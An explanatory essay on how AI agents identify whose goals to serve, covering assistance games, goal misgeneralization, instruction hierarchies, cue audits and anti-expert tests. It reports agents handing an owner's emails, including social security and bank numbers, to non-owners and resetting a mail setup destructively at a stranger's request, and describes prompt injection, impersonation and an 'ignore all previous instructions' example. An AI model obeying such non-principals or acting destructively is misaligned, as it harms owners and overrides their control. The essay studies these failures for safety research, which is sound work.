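# Principal identification in goal-inferring agents: learned cues that stand in for authority

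## What it means for an agent to identify its principal

An AI agent's principal is the person or body whose goals it should serve. The term comes from economics, where a principal is a party, such as an employer, for whom an agent, such as an employee, acts. Principal identification is the task of working out which of the parties whose words or actions reach the agent is its principal. The question rarely comes up when one person types into one window, but it comes up constantly once the agent reads email, browses the web or joins a group chat.

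*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six language-model agents deployed on Discord, a group chat service. Each had an owner, an email account, stored files and the ability to run commands on its own machine. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agent Ash belonged to Chris, but when Aditya said that time was running out and asked for a table of all mail since the day before, Ash handed over 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to Aditya. After a further request, it also provided the full text of nine emails. Two other agents, built on a different model, ran file and shell commands for a visitor without involving their owner. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities and did not estimate how often agents fail, so these episodes show only that such failures happen.

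Goal inference means working out what a party wants from its actions, words or feedback. Ash did this part of the job well, and Aditya got the table in the format requested. But Chris, not Aditya, had legitimate authority over Ash. Legitimate authority is the standing to direct an agent. It comes from whoever set the agent up and does not depend on how a party looks or sounds.

An agent cannot see authority directly, so it has to rely on observable cues such as who is speaking, in what style, or how early in the prompt. Sometimes a cue matches authority throughout training and the agent comes to rely on the cue instead, which makes the cue a proxy. For example, an agent trained only on conversations with one person, who was always in charge, could learn to serve whoever is talking, and nobody would notice until a second person joined the chat.

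### Two probabilities

Let $h$ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has seen and done so far. The agent should choose the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i P(i \text{ is the principal} \mid h) \sum_g P(g \mid h, i)\, U_g(a)$$

Here $i$ ranges over the parties and $g$ over possible goals. The first probability is the chance, given the history, that party $i$ is the principal. The second is the chance that party $i$ wants $g$, given the same history and supposing that $i$ is the principal. $U_g(a)$ measures how well action $a$ serves goal $g$. The agent multiplies these three quantities, sums over goals and parties, and takes the action with the highest total.

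An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision depends on the first probability. Ash must decide whether to send the table. Sending is worth 1 to Aditya, and not sending is worth 0 to anybody. Ash estimates a 0.8 probability that Chris wants the mail kept private, in which case sending scores −10. Otherwise Chris is glad to help a colleague, and sending scores 1. If Chris is the principal, sending is therefore worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 1 = −7.8. If Aditya has a 10 per cent chance of being the principal and Chris has the rest, sending is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−7.8) = −6.92, and Ash should refuse. If Aditya's chance rises to 95 per cent, perhaps because Aditya is the one talking, the total is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−7.8) = 0.56, and Ash sends the table even though its estimate of what Chris wants has not changed.

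This formula is an idealisation that assumes a single principal and a common scale for comparing different parties' goals. It is not enough for an agent that answers to several principals at once. A trained network also need not contain any such numbers. The formula is useful mainly for locating mistakes. It also allows for caution, because checking with Chris first is one of the actions the agent can choose, and often the best one while the first probability is spread over several people.

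Most work on goal inference studies the second probability and takes the first as settled. Principal identification is about the first.

### The assistance game names its human

The best-known formal model of a helpful machine leaves out the first probability. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines what researchers now also call the assistance game. Two players, "a human or principal" H and a robot R, act in a shared world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human cares about. Only H sees θ at the start, so R has to learn it from what H does.

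The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out an obvious flaw in simply handing that function to the robot: a robot that watches people make coffee should not end up wanting coffee. Their remedy is to give the robot one fixed objective, the human's reward, and let it learn what that reward is. They prove that the robot can then play optimally by tracking only the current state of the world and its belief about θ. In the terms used above, the probability that H is the principal equals 1 by construction, and the formula shrinks to

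$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, U_\theta(a)$$

One of their examples shows the omission clearly. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ and 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ). The robot should therefore make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

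A stranger might walk up to the bench first and make two staples. The game has no variable for whether those staples count as evidence about θ. Whoever connects the robot's sensors decides, before play begins, whether the staples enter as H's move or as part of the environment.

This is a fair simplification for a robot alone with one person, and later work kept it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduces the computation needed to solve the game and drops the assumption that the human acts rationally, but still takes the human user as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention an extension to a group of humans with competing objectives. That would change how many people the robot serves but wouldn't give it a way to recognise them. They also write that misalignment in AI comes entirely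 from the principal knowing the correct reward function when the agent does not. This holds only after somebody has settled whose reward function is correct.

### Correct training, wrong party

An agent can learn to serve the wrong party even when its training never rewarded it for doing so. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem. A model misgeneralizes its goal when, in a new setting, it keeps the capabilities the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits a different goal that also led to good performance in training. The training feedback is correct throughout, unlike in specification gaming, where the model does what the designers mistakenly rewarded.

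Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a little tuning or prompting would get it to do the task well. They say a model "has" a goal if its behaviour looks like a good solution to some task. They make no claim about whether the model has desires or explicitly represents a goal inside the network.

Their simplest demonstration is a grid on which an agent collects apples and avoids monsters. Shields protect it from monsters but give no reward. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it destroyed the monsters and then kept gathering shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters and did not make this mistake. The short episodes did contain the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since apples gave reward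 and shields never did, but telling them apart made too little difference to the score.

The same ambiguity can arise between parties as between apples and shields. "Serve whoever has authority" and "serve whoever is nearby" earn identical rewards as long as the nearby party always has authority. Which rule the agent learns then depends on the learning method's biases and on chance factors such as the network's random starting values. Shah and colleagues' running example is close to this case, since an agent that learned alongside an expert partner goes on to follow a partner that leads it the wrong way.

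An agent that cannot tell two speakers apart lacks a capability, so its failure to identify its owner is not evidence of goal misgeneralization. To diagnose goal misgeneralization, a tester needs some evidence that the same agent would pick out its owner after light tuning or with a clearer prompt.

### Three failures that look alike

In a second case, Natalie, who was not Ash's owner, emailed Ash a made-up password in confidence and then wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole mail setup, asked Natalie to confirm, and did it. Chris had to reinstall the mail by hand, and the email was still on the provider's server.

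Three different failures could have produced the same log. Ash may have mistaken Natalie for its principal, which would be an error in the first probability. It may have known that it worked for Chris but wrongly assumed that he would want a visitor's secret kept in almost any circumstances, which would be an error in the second. Or it may have had both probabilities right and gone against Chris anyway, taking an action that its own estimates did not favour.

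A model's account of its past behaviour is weak evidence of what produced it, so Ash's post the next day, which claimed that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures", does not establish that it disobeyed deliberately. Shapira and colleagues do not claim to have established a conflict of values, and they give more weight to the possibility that Ash did not understand that the reset would also cut off its owner. That would be a mistake about $U_g(a)$, the effects of the action, which a more competent agent would avoid.

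Experiments can pull the three apart where a log cannot. If the tester makes Natalie the owner and changes nothing else, an agent that tracks authority should treat her request differently. If it behaves exactly as before, it was probably following a cue. If a plain statement of what Chris wants puts the behaviour right, the agent had misread its principal's goal. An agent that names Chris as its owner, states correctly what Chris wants and still does the opposite has failed to obey. (Even then some doubt remains, since a model can give one answer when asked and act on another.)

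The distinction is easy to lose in practice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, has a single risk category for an assistant that pursues the wrong objective, whether because of misalignment, misunderstanding the task, or being misled by a third party, for instance through instructions hidden in a website. The remedies are the same for all three causes: follow the chain of command, consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user, and ask for clarification. Asking helps an assistant that is unsure what its user meant, but it helps much less if the assistant asks the wrong person.

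Doing what a stranger asks is not always a failure either. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, as distinct from people whose interests merely deserve consideration. A translator working for one party can be honest and courteous to the other without working for both. If Chris wants colleagues to get help, Ash should help Aditya because that is what Chris wants.

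### Roles, tags and the order of authority

Developers of language models write down an order of authority and train models to follow it, so the models do not have to identify their principals by inference alone. A chat model's input is a list of messages, each with a message role that labels its source. In OpenAI's scheme, "system" marks messages from OpenAI, "developer" marks those from the company that built the application, and "user" marks those from the person using it. "Assistant" marks the model's own earlier output, and "tool" marks the results of programs it has called, such as a web search. The application, not the model, sets the role.

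Before the model reads this list, software turns it into one sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Special tokens called role tags mark where each role's text begins and ends. The model relies on these tags to tell a user's sentence from the same sentence on a web page.

The instruction hierarchy ranks roles by intended priority, with system above user and user above tool output. OpenAI calls its version the chain of command. "Root" rules rank highest. They come only from the *Model Spec*, and no message can override them. System, developer and user messages follow, then guidelines that context alone can override. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that may give hints but no solutions, and a pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve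 the problem. The tutor should offer a hint. OpenAI adopted the present order in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October 2025 it clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, where this fits what the user intends. The August 2026 update lists no change to the order. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the specification.

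Anthropic lists three kinds of principal for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and developers that build on the models) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but Anthropic says the order is not strict, since operators cannot override certain entitlements of users. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. An Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt, for example, is an operator. When one copy of Claude directs others, it is their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information rather than instructions. Claude should likewise take note of any instructions in an email that a user shares, but not obey them.

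These rules rank channels, but a channel can hold more than one person. An application that passes a group chat to a model may put everybody's messages under the user role. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level. Read literally, this rule would let a stranger overrule the owner by writing last. The developer can add a message saying that only Chris may give instructions. This helps, but the model must then work out which messages come from Chris.

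### Displayed identity and verified authority

A name beside a chat message, an email signature, and a sentence that begins "I am the owner" are all displayed identities, which anyone can produce. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing them with verified authority. Verification requires something the sender cannot simply write, such as a login that the application checks against its record of who owns the agent. Impersonation, in which a party presents itself as the principal in order to be obeyed, works when an agent accepts a displayed identity without verifying it. Anthropic tells its models to assume by default that they are not talking to Anthropic and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company.

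A correct role does not establish who wrote the text either. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary. The last line of the article tells the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. A genuine user sent the whole message under the user role, but a stranger wrote that line. OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary, point out the odd request and not act on it unless the user confirms. In applications built on OpenAI's programming interface, the assistant also cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

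Verification also requires checking authority, because someone can be who they say they are and still have no authority to make a request. Aditya approached another agent, Jarvis, under Aditya's own name, so even a perfect identity check would have confirmed it. Aditya mentioned Jarvis's owner and said that an entire team would be writing in about an urgent project. Jarvis returned emails that contained the owner's social security number and bank account number.

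## Finding the cues that training rewards as signs of authority

Before training an agent, a developer can search the training episodes for cues that the agent might learn to rely on in place of authority. Training rewards relying on a cue only if the cue usually identifies the party with authority in those episodes, so the developer can count how often each cue does.

### The cue audit

The count, here called a cue audit, has four steps.

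1. List the parties in each training episode whose words or actions reach the agent, and mark the principal. Include easily forgotten parties, such as the author of a web page that the agent reads.
2. List every feature the agent can observe that separates the principal from the others, such as colour, position, timing, wording or input channel.
3. For each feature, count the episodes in which it picks out somebody other than the principal.
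4. Repeat the count using only the episodes in which the parties want different things.

The last step matters because the agent can't learn whom to serve from an episode in which everybody wants the same thing. If two parties each want lemons or plums at random, they want the same fruit in half the episodes.

Let $d_c$ be the share of episodes that cue $c$ gets wrong on this last count, and let $L$ be the average reward the agent loses in such an episode by serving the wrong party. An agent that always serves the principal then earns more than an agent that always serves whoever the cue picks out, by

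$$J_{\text{authority}} - J_c = d_c L$$

When $d_c$ is zero, more training of the same kind will not separate the two. When $d_c$ is small, the reward favours authority only weakly. Shah and colleagues' shield-gathering agent received a weak signal of this sort but still learned the wrong goal.

In an episode with only one candidate party, every feature of that party automatically coincides with authority, so the audit should report separately how many episodes had at least two candidates. If none did, every feature of the principal is a possible proxy. Even if the audit finds no disagreement in 1,000 randomly sampled episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

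The list of features will never be complete. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studied conflicting instructions in 14 open-weight language models. All three chat formats it used put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message. Being next to the tool descriptions therefore distinguishes a developer's policy from the same words sent as a user message, but few auditors would think to list that feature.

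### Three meta-trained assistants

Meta-training trains an agent on many tasks with different goals, so that it learns to work out the current goal within an episode. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together, a principal and an assistant. Both move around a five-by-five grid that holds ten objects of two kinds, and only the principal's input shows which kind to collect. The pair gains 1 point for each correct object and loses 1 for each wrong one, whoever picks it up. An episode lasts ten steps.

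The assistant has a memory that carries information from step to step and resets when the episode ends. It sees no reward during the episode, and the training procedure adjusts its weights only afterwards. To raise the score, it has to learn to interpret the principal's movements.

The assistant did this well. On layouts that neither network had seen, the pair averaged 4.6 points, against 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 when the assistant could also see the target. An assistant without memory never collected an object. When Woodward and colleagues penalized the principal for moving, it gave a brief hint or stood still, and the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. In a version where each could see only one cell around itself, the assistant stayed with the principal until the principal's movement revealed the target. In another version, the assistant stepped into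 the principal's view, in effect asking a question, and the principal answered by moving a step closer or staying put.

Ten people then took the principal's place in a version with lemons, plums and image input. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12 per cent of the shared games, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. In the other games, people scored about as well with the assistant as its original partner had.

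In the grid versions, the cue audit finds one input bit that shows where the principal is and another that shows where the assistant is. In the image version, the principal is pink and the assistant blue. No third party ever appears, so the assistant could not have served the wrong person in any of the 15 million episodes (150,000 batches of 100) in each grid training run. The people in the user study controlled the pink figure, so the 12 per cent were errors about what the principal wanted, and the study could not have revealed an error about who the principal was.

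*Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), a companion paper by the same researchers, reduces the task to a row of five cells. Objects appear at alternate ends of the row, and the informed agent, called the "prime", loses 0.1 points for every move. Working alone, the prime moved about 29 times per episode and earned 5.99 points on average. With a trained helper it moved about four times, and the reward rose to 9.29 out of an expected maximum of 10. The prime collected the first object if it was good. Otherwise it stayed where it was, and the helper inferred that the other kind was good. Here too, one bit marked the prime in every episode.

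Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, came closer to varying the party being helped. They trained four kinds of agent, each walking to a different goal on a seven-by-seven grid. A helper watched an agent take the first four steps of four episodes, then saw the same agent in a new layout and had one chance to open a gap in a wall. The helper received the agent's reward, which penalised every step, minus 1 if it opened the wall. Watching the agent beforehand raised the helper's average return from −4.82 to −4.66. Preliminary training in predicting the agents' moves or goals raised it further to −4.59, and telling the helper the goal outright gave −4.48. Watching and preliminary training together achieved about two thirds of the improvement that came from knowing the goal.

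The helper served agents of all four kinds, but only one at a time, and it always received that agent's location through the same input channel. It also always had to help the same agent it had watched. To vary the principal, Keurulainen and colleagues would have needed to let the helper watch two agents and then put both at the wall, with only one entitled to its help.

More recent work still uses a single principal. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025) helps one user build houses in Minecraft and handles more than $10^{400}$ possible goals for that user. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) tests whether agents can interpret incomplete instructions from one principal.

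*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) builds the principal's identity into the equation its assistant uses to calculate how probable each goal is, given what the human has done and said. Since the assistant acts too, a careless calculation could treat the assistant's inactivity as evidence that the human wants something that needs no help. The equation avoids this by counting only the human's actions as evidence, which works because the programmer has already labelled which actions are the human's.

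### Randomising goals leaves identity fixed

All three meta-trained assistants faced goals that changed from episode to episode. It is tempting to conclude that they learned to serve whoever the principal happened to be, but the arithmetic of the audit rules this out. The share of episodes in which a cue is wrong is an average over goals:

$$P(c \text{ is wrong}) = \sum_g P(g)\, P(c \text{ is wrong} \mid g)$$

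If the pink figure is the principal whatever the goal, every term is zero. Adding goals or changing their mix changes only the weights $P(g)$, so the total stays at zero whether the goals are two kinds of fruit or $10^{400}$ houses.

To randomise identity, a developer has to put at least two possible principals with different goals in the same episode and choose the real one at random, independently of colour, starting position and timing. The agent also needs a sign of authority it can read. Without one, it can at best learn to guess or hedge.

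Woodward and colleagues instead propose training each assistant with a population of principals. Their pairs had developed private habits. In one experiment, both agents tended to open with the same move every time, but the direction of that move differed between training runs. A population would probably make the assistant better at reading unfamiliar principals, but it would give the assistant no practice in choosing between principals, because each episode would still contain only one.

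In Woodward and colleagues' question-and-answer experiment, every episode started from the same step. The trained principal answered when the assistant came into view early, but in one recorded episode it did not respond when the assistant appeared late. Woodward and colleagues suggest that starting the agents at different random steps might prevent such time-dependent behaviour. One recorded episode is weak evidence, and the principal had learned the timing, not the assistant. But an assistant trained by the same method could just as easily learn to rely on a marker of identity that never varied in training.

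### Four cues that training tends to favour

Proximity is built into some of these experiments. In the one-cell version, the principal and assistant started on the same square and the assistant could see nobody more than a cell away, so everything it learned about the goal came from an agent close by. A household robot would be in a similar position if the person training it always stood within range of its camera and microphone while everyone else stayed away. Standing close would then identify the principal only until a visitor came near.

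Speaking first is associated with authority because the party that knows the goal has something to convey. In the companion paper, the prime moved mostly at the start of an episode and then left the work to the helper. A helper that does not yet know what to collect has good reason to wait. Chat training has the same pattern, since the user must ask before the assistant can answer.

In ordinary chat data, the first person to speak is usually the only one. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example requests and answers, normally puts every request under a single user role. Group chats usually go under the same role, with the speakers' names written into the text. An audit of such training data would find very few episodes with two candidate principals, and in the rest no cue could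 point to anyone other than the person with authority.

No published experiment seems to vary which of several people speaks first while holding their authority fixed. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on conflicting requests from groups of two to ten people but report no comparison of speaking orders. Laddha and colleagues varied the order of instruction sources, such as a user message and a tool result, but not the order of people.

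The closest evidence comes from AI systems that debate each other. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker language model and one stronger model answer multiple-choice questions in turn for four rounds, then took the majority answer. They tested each team with the stronger model speaking first and with it speaking last, using ten pairings of models and four sets of questions. When the stronger model spoke last, it lost much of its influence and the teams were less accurate. This shows that order can sway a group's conclusion, but not that a model obeys whoever spoke first, because no speaker had authority over another.

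Results about order do not carry over easily from one setting to another. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that rearranged independently written opinions in a model's input and found the opposite effect, with later opinions having more influence. In a live debate, later speakers have read the earlier ones and may have changed their minds, whereas rearranging finished texts changes only their order. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) involves human speakers and reports that all the models it tested except GPT-5 showed some bias related to speaking order, but those models were summarising debates rather than deciding whom to obey.

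Developers conventionally put their instructions at the top of the prompt, so position usually coincides with authority. Some models' chat templates, the rules that turn a list of messages into one sequence, enforce this order. The template for Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, rejects any system message that does not come first, so training on data formatted this way never separates the system role from its position. The same template applies after release, so system messages cannot appear late then either. Position and authority can still diverge if an application sends no system message, because the text at the top may then be a user's request or a pasted document. Laddha and colleagues found that position affects which instruction a model follows, though the effect differs between model families.

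An agent may also favour parties that resemble its principals in training. Woodward and colleagues' assistants each learned alongside a single partner network, and they misread people more often than they misread that partner. A stranger who moved like the partner might therefore be easier for the assistant to follow than its real principal. For language models, the equivalent cue is writing style. Most of the requests they learn from appear under the user role and are worded the way users write, so text that sounds like a user usually comes from one. Measurements of how models represent roles suggest that style does influence them.

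### A worked example with a first speaker and a badge

Suppose that two parties want different things and exactly one of them is the principal. The agent has two cues. The principal speaks first in 99 per cent of training episodes. The principal also wears a badge, which stands for any readable sign of authority, such as a login status, and the agent reads it correctly 97 per cent of the time. The errors are independent, and nothing else separates the parties. The figures are invented. They give four kinds of episode:

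| Is the first speaker the principal? | Does the badge reading pick out the principal? | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 96.03% |
| Yes | No | 2.97% |
| No | Yes | 0.97% |
| No | No | 0.03% |

The cues conflict in the two middle rows, which together make up 3.94 per cent of episodes. The first speaker is the principal in 2.97 of those percentage points and the badge is right in the other 0.97, so when the cues conflict, the first speaker is the principal about 75 per cent of the time. Combining the odds gives the same result. Speaking first favours one party by 99 to 1 and the badge favours the other by 97 to 3, or 32.3 to 1, which makes the combined odds 99 to 32.3 in favour of the first speaker.

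An ideal learner, one that knows all these frequencies exactly, should therefore side with the first speaker whenever the cues conflict. Since it also serves the first speaker when the cues agree, the badge never changes its decision, and the learner is right 99 per cent of the time. A real network in this position gains nothing by learning to read badges.

Suppose that after release either party is equally likely to speak first. An agent that always follows the first speaker is then right half the time, while one that followed the badge would be right 97 per cent of the time. The agent cannot detect the change from a single episode, because a conflict between the cues looks the same as it did in training. A developer who logs both cues over many episodes can detect it without knowing who the principal was in any of them, because conflicts rise from about 4 per cent of episodes to 50 per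 cent.

The general condition is simple. Let the proxy be right in a share $p$ of training episodes, the readable sign of authority in a share $q$, and both together in a share $r$. Among the conflicts, the proxy is right in a share $p - r$ of all episodes and the sign of authority in a share $q - r$. The ideal learner follows the proxy when

$$p - r > q - r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > q$$

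Training therefore favors the proxy whenever it is more reliable than the sign of authority. This holds even if the errors are not independent, because $r$ cancels out. Independence affects only how confident the learner should be.

Several weak proxies can also together outweigh a more reliable sign of authority. Two independent cues that are each right 90 per cent of the time give odds of 9 to 1 separately and 81 to 1 combined, compared with 32.3 to 1 for the badge. An auditor who only compares the cues with the badge one at a time would miss this.

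The example suggests two changes a developer could make. The developer could add episodes in which the principal does not speak first. Once these exceed 3 per cent of the total, the ideal learner follows the badge in a conflict, although a real network may still rely on whichever cue is easier to learn. The developer could also let the agent check with a reliable outside source, such as a record of who owns it. If serving the right party earns a reward of 1 and serving the wrong one earns 0, checking is worthwhile in a conflict as long as the penalty for it is less than about 0.25. This gives the agent a reason to read the badge, because it needs the badge to notice a conflict. The incentive is small, though, since checking would add less than 0.01 to the average reward per episode even with no penalty.

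### Whether the proxy problem has moved

Meta-training fixes one kind of misgeneralization. An agent trained only to collect lemons may keep collecting them for someone who wants plums, whereas an assistant trained on both has to find out which one the person wants. The objection is that this only moves the proxy problem from identifying the goal to identifying whose goal to pursue.

The worked example supports the objection. Even if the agent can tell exactly what each party wants, its success rate falls from 99 to 50 per cent when speaking order stops being informative, entirely because it serves the wrong party more often. Better goal inference cannot recover any of this loss and may make matters worse, since the agent will carry out the wrong party's wishes more competently.

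The experimental case is less complete. None of the three meta-trained assistants ever encountered a second possible principal, so nobody has shown that they would follow the wrong one. The closest result comes from Shah and colleagues, whose agent kept following a partner after the partner began to mislead it. "Moved" also slightly overstates how well meta-training worked, because Woodward and colleagues' assistant still misread its principal's goal in 12 per cent of games with people.

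Even if one problem has only replaced another, identifying an agent's owner may be more manageable than listing everything the owner will want, which nobody can do. A company can record who owns each agent and have software check the record.

One reply to the objection is that language models may already have learned a concept of authority before anyone trains them as assistants, because their earlier training data includes a great deal of text about owners, employers and permission. Yang and colleagues provide some support for this. They gave each person in a group a stated level of authority and asked models which of their conflicting requests to accept. On a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals, Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9. Other recent models did much worse, including GPT-5.4 at 74.4.

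But a model that learns the concept of authority from text can also learn proxies for it. In a further test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the people with the most junior job titles and told the models that authority did not depend on title. Three of the four models performed about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in carrying out the instructions fell from 70.3 to 63.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied partly on seniority.

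Job titles are also easy to type. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) uses prompts in which a CEO's instruction conflicts with an intern's, both written in one user message. Laddha and colleagues cite work by Geng and colleagues in which this kind of wording influenced models more than the system role did.

The reply therefore succeeds only if someone gives the model accurate information about who has authority and who sent each message, and later training leaves the model's use of that information intact. The reply is strongest when the audit finds no disagreement and the agent can read authority perfectly. Both rules then earn the same reward, and the model's existing inclinations may well decide which one it follows. The reply is weaker in the badge case, where the proxy earns more reward than the sign of authority and training pushes the model away from a concept it already has.

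Another reply is that the agent can tolerate a wrong first guess because feedback within the episode will correct it. In the companion paper, Woodward and colleagues noticed that the prime sometimes signalled again after the helper had done badly. Those signals corrected a mistake about the goal, however, and the helper did not have to work out whose signals to follow.

An agent can correct a mistake about who its principal is only if it gets feedback that depends on the principal's identity. Suppose an agent has learned to rely on speaking order alone and is serving the first speaker, with odds of 99 to 1 that this is right. It is corrected in 90 per cent of cases when it serves the wrong party and in 2 per cent when it serves the right one. One correction divides the odds by 45, leaving them at 2.2 to 1, so the agent should keep serving the first speaker. It should switch only after a second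 independent correction, by which time it may have already handed the emails to the wrong party.

Those figures assume that the corrections come from the principal. If a stranger would complain about being ignored as often as the principal would, a complaint is equally likely whether or not the agent is serving the right party, and the odds stay at 99 to 1. To treat the complaint as a correction, the agent would already have to know who was entitled to make it. A channel that only the principal can use, such as a confirmation through the owner's login, avoids this problem. A reward signal during the episode could too, but somebody would have to define the reward for each new task, which goal inference was meant to make unnecessary.

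## Testing whether an agent follows a misleading partner

A cue-conflict test puts a cue in conflict with legitimate authority to see which one the agent follows. The simplest version keeps the environment the same but replaces the party the agent learned to follow with one that misleads it. Shah and colleagues ran this version on an agent that other researchers at Google DeepMind had built for a different purpose.

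### An agent that learns the way from a partner

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, wanted an agent that could learn a new behaviour by watching someone else and still remember it after that person had left, which they call cultural transmission. Their agent moves through a simulated 3D world with bumpy ground and obstacles. It scores by entering randomly placed coloured spheres in a hidden order that changes with every episode. The order is a loop that the agent can follow in either direction. The agent always earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and 1 more for each correct sphere after that. It loses 1 point for a wrong sphere, then continues as if that sphere had been its first.

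With five spheres there are 12 possible loops, so guessing usually fails. In training, a scripted "expert bot" that knew the order went round the loop where the agent could see it. The agent got no direct reward for following the bot, but it scored higher when it did. The software also hid the bot for parts of an episode, so the agent had to remember the route.

An auxiliary loss trained the network to predict where the nearest other player stood relative to the agent. The true position was used only to compute this loss, never as an input. Agents trained without the loss did not solve even part of the task. The agent also observed its own past reward, which Woodward and colleagues' assistant did not, so it could in principle detect that it was losing points.

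To measure how much the agent gained from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues computed a number equivalent to

$$\frac{F + H - 2S}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score. The agent scores $F$ with the expert present throughout, $H$ with the expert present only for the first half, and $S$ with no expert. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0, one that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers gets about 1.

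The software also used this number to adjust the range of tasks during training, widening the range when the number rose above 0.85 and narrowing it when the number fell below 0.75. In a separate run on a small flat world, without this adjustment, the agent learned to follow the bot, then to remember, and finally to work out the order by experiment. By then it no longer needed the bot, and the number fell back towards 0. The adjustment prevented that last stage, so the agent kept relying on a partner that was always right.

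### The anti-expert test

Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with an expert, with a bot that acted at random, and with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They used worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres, ran 100 random set-ups for each pairing, and left the partner in view throughout.

The agent kept following the anti-expert and ended with a significantly negative score, far worse than a random policy. Doing nothing or acting at random usually earns 0 or 1. The agent could still navigate around the obstacles. When Shah and colleagues instead flipped the agent's view vertically, it lost that ability and got stuck in one place, which lowered its score much less than skilfully following the wrong partner did.

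Shah and colleagues wanted the agent to follow at first, since the partner might be right, and to start exploring once a sphere gave a negative reward. The penalties contain enough information to identify the correct loop. Suppose it is A, B, C, D, E and the anti-expert visits A, C, E, B, D. The penalty at C shows that A and C are not neighbours, which leaves 6 of the 12 possible loops. The penalty at E shows that C and E are not neighbours either, so C must lie between B and D, and 2 loops remain. The penalty at B rules out one of those, leaving only the correct loop.

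An agent that reasoned perfectly would know the order after four spheres, with a score of −2. It could then collect a point at every sphere and reach +4 by the tenth. An agent that followed the anti-expert all the way would have −8, and one that followed a real expert would have +10. (An anti-expert that went back and forth between two spheres would reveal less.)

Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen the problem. They plotted four episodes with different bot behaviour:

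| What the bot did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Stayed away for the whole episode | Failed to solve the task |
| Ran a correct route for 900 steps, then a wrong one | Followed it onto the wrong route |
| Ran a correct route for half the episode, then vanished | Continued on the correct route |
| Ran a wrong route for half the episode, then vanished | Continued on the wrong route |

The first row gives a reason to doubt that this is goal misgeneralization, which requires that the agent be capable of the intended behaviour. If the agent could not find the order alone, perhaps exploring would not have helped it with the anti-expert either. But it could have done better without exploring, since there was no penalty for standing still.

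The second row is stronger evidence. The agent had already gone around a correct route, and the third row shows that it could continue such a route from memory. It still gave up a route that was earning points to follow a bot that was losing them. Each row comes from a single episode, so the table shows that this can happen but not how often.

Nobody designed the agent to fail in this way. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the researchers say that the case involved "no coaxing at all", unlike most of their other examples. It is therefore better evidence than those examples that ordinary training can produce an agent that follows a misleading partner, although one case doesn't show how often this happens.

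### Presence, proximity and skill

The test shows that the agent relied on its partner, but not which of the partner's features it relied on. In training, the partner was the only other player, so it was the nearest one, and it always moved with skill. A cue audit would find that a partner with these features was never a bad guide in training.

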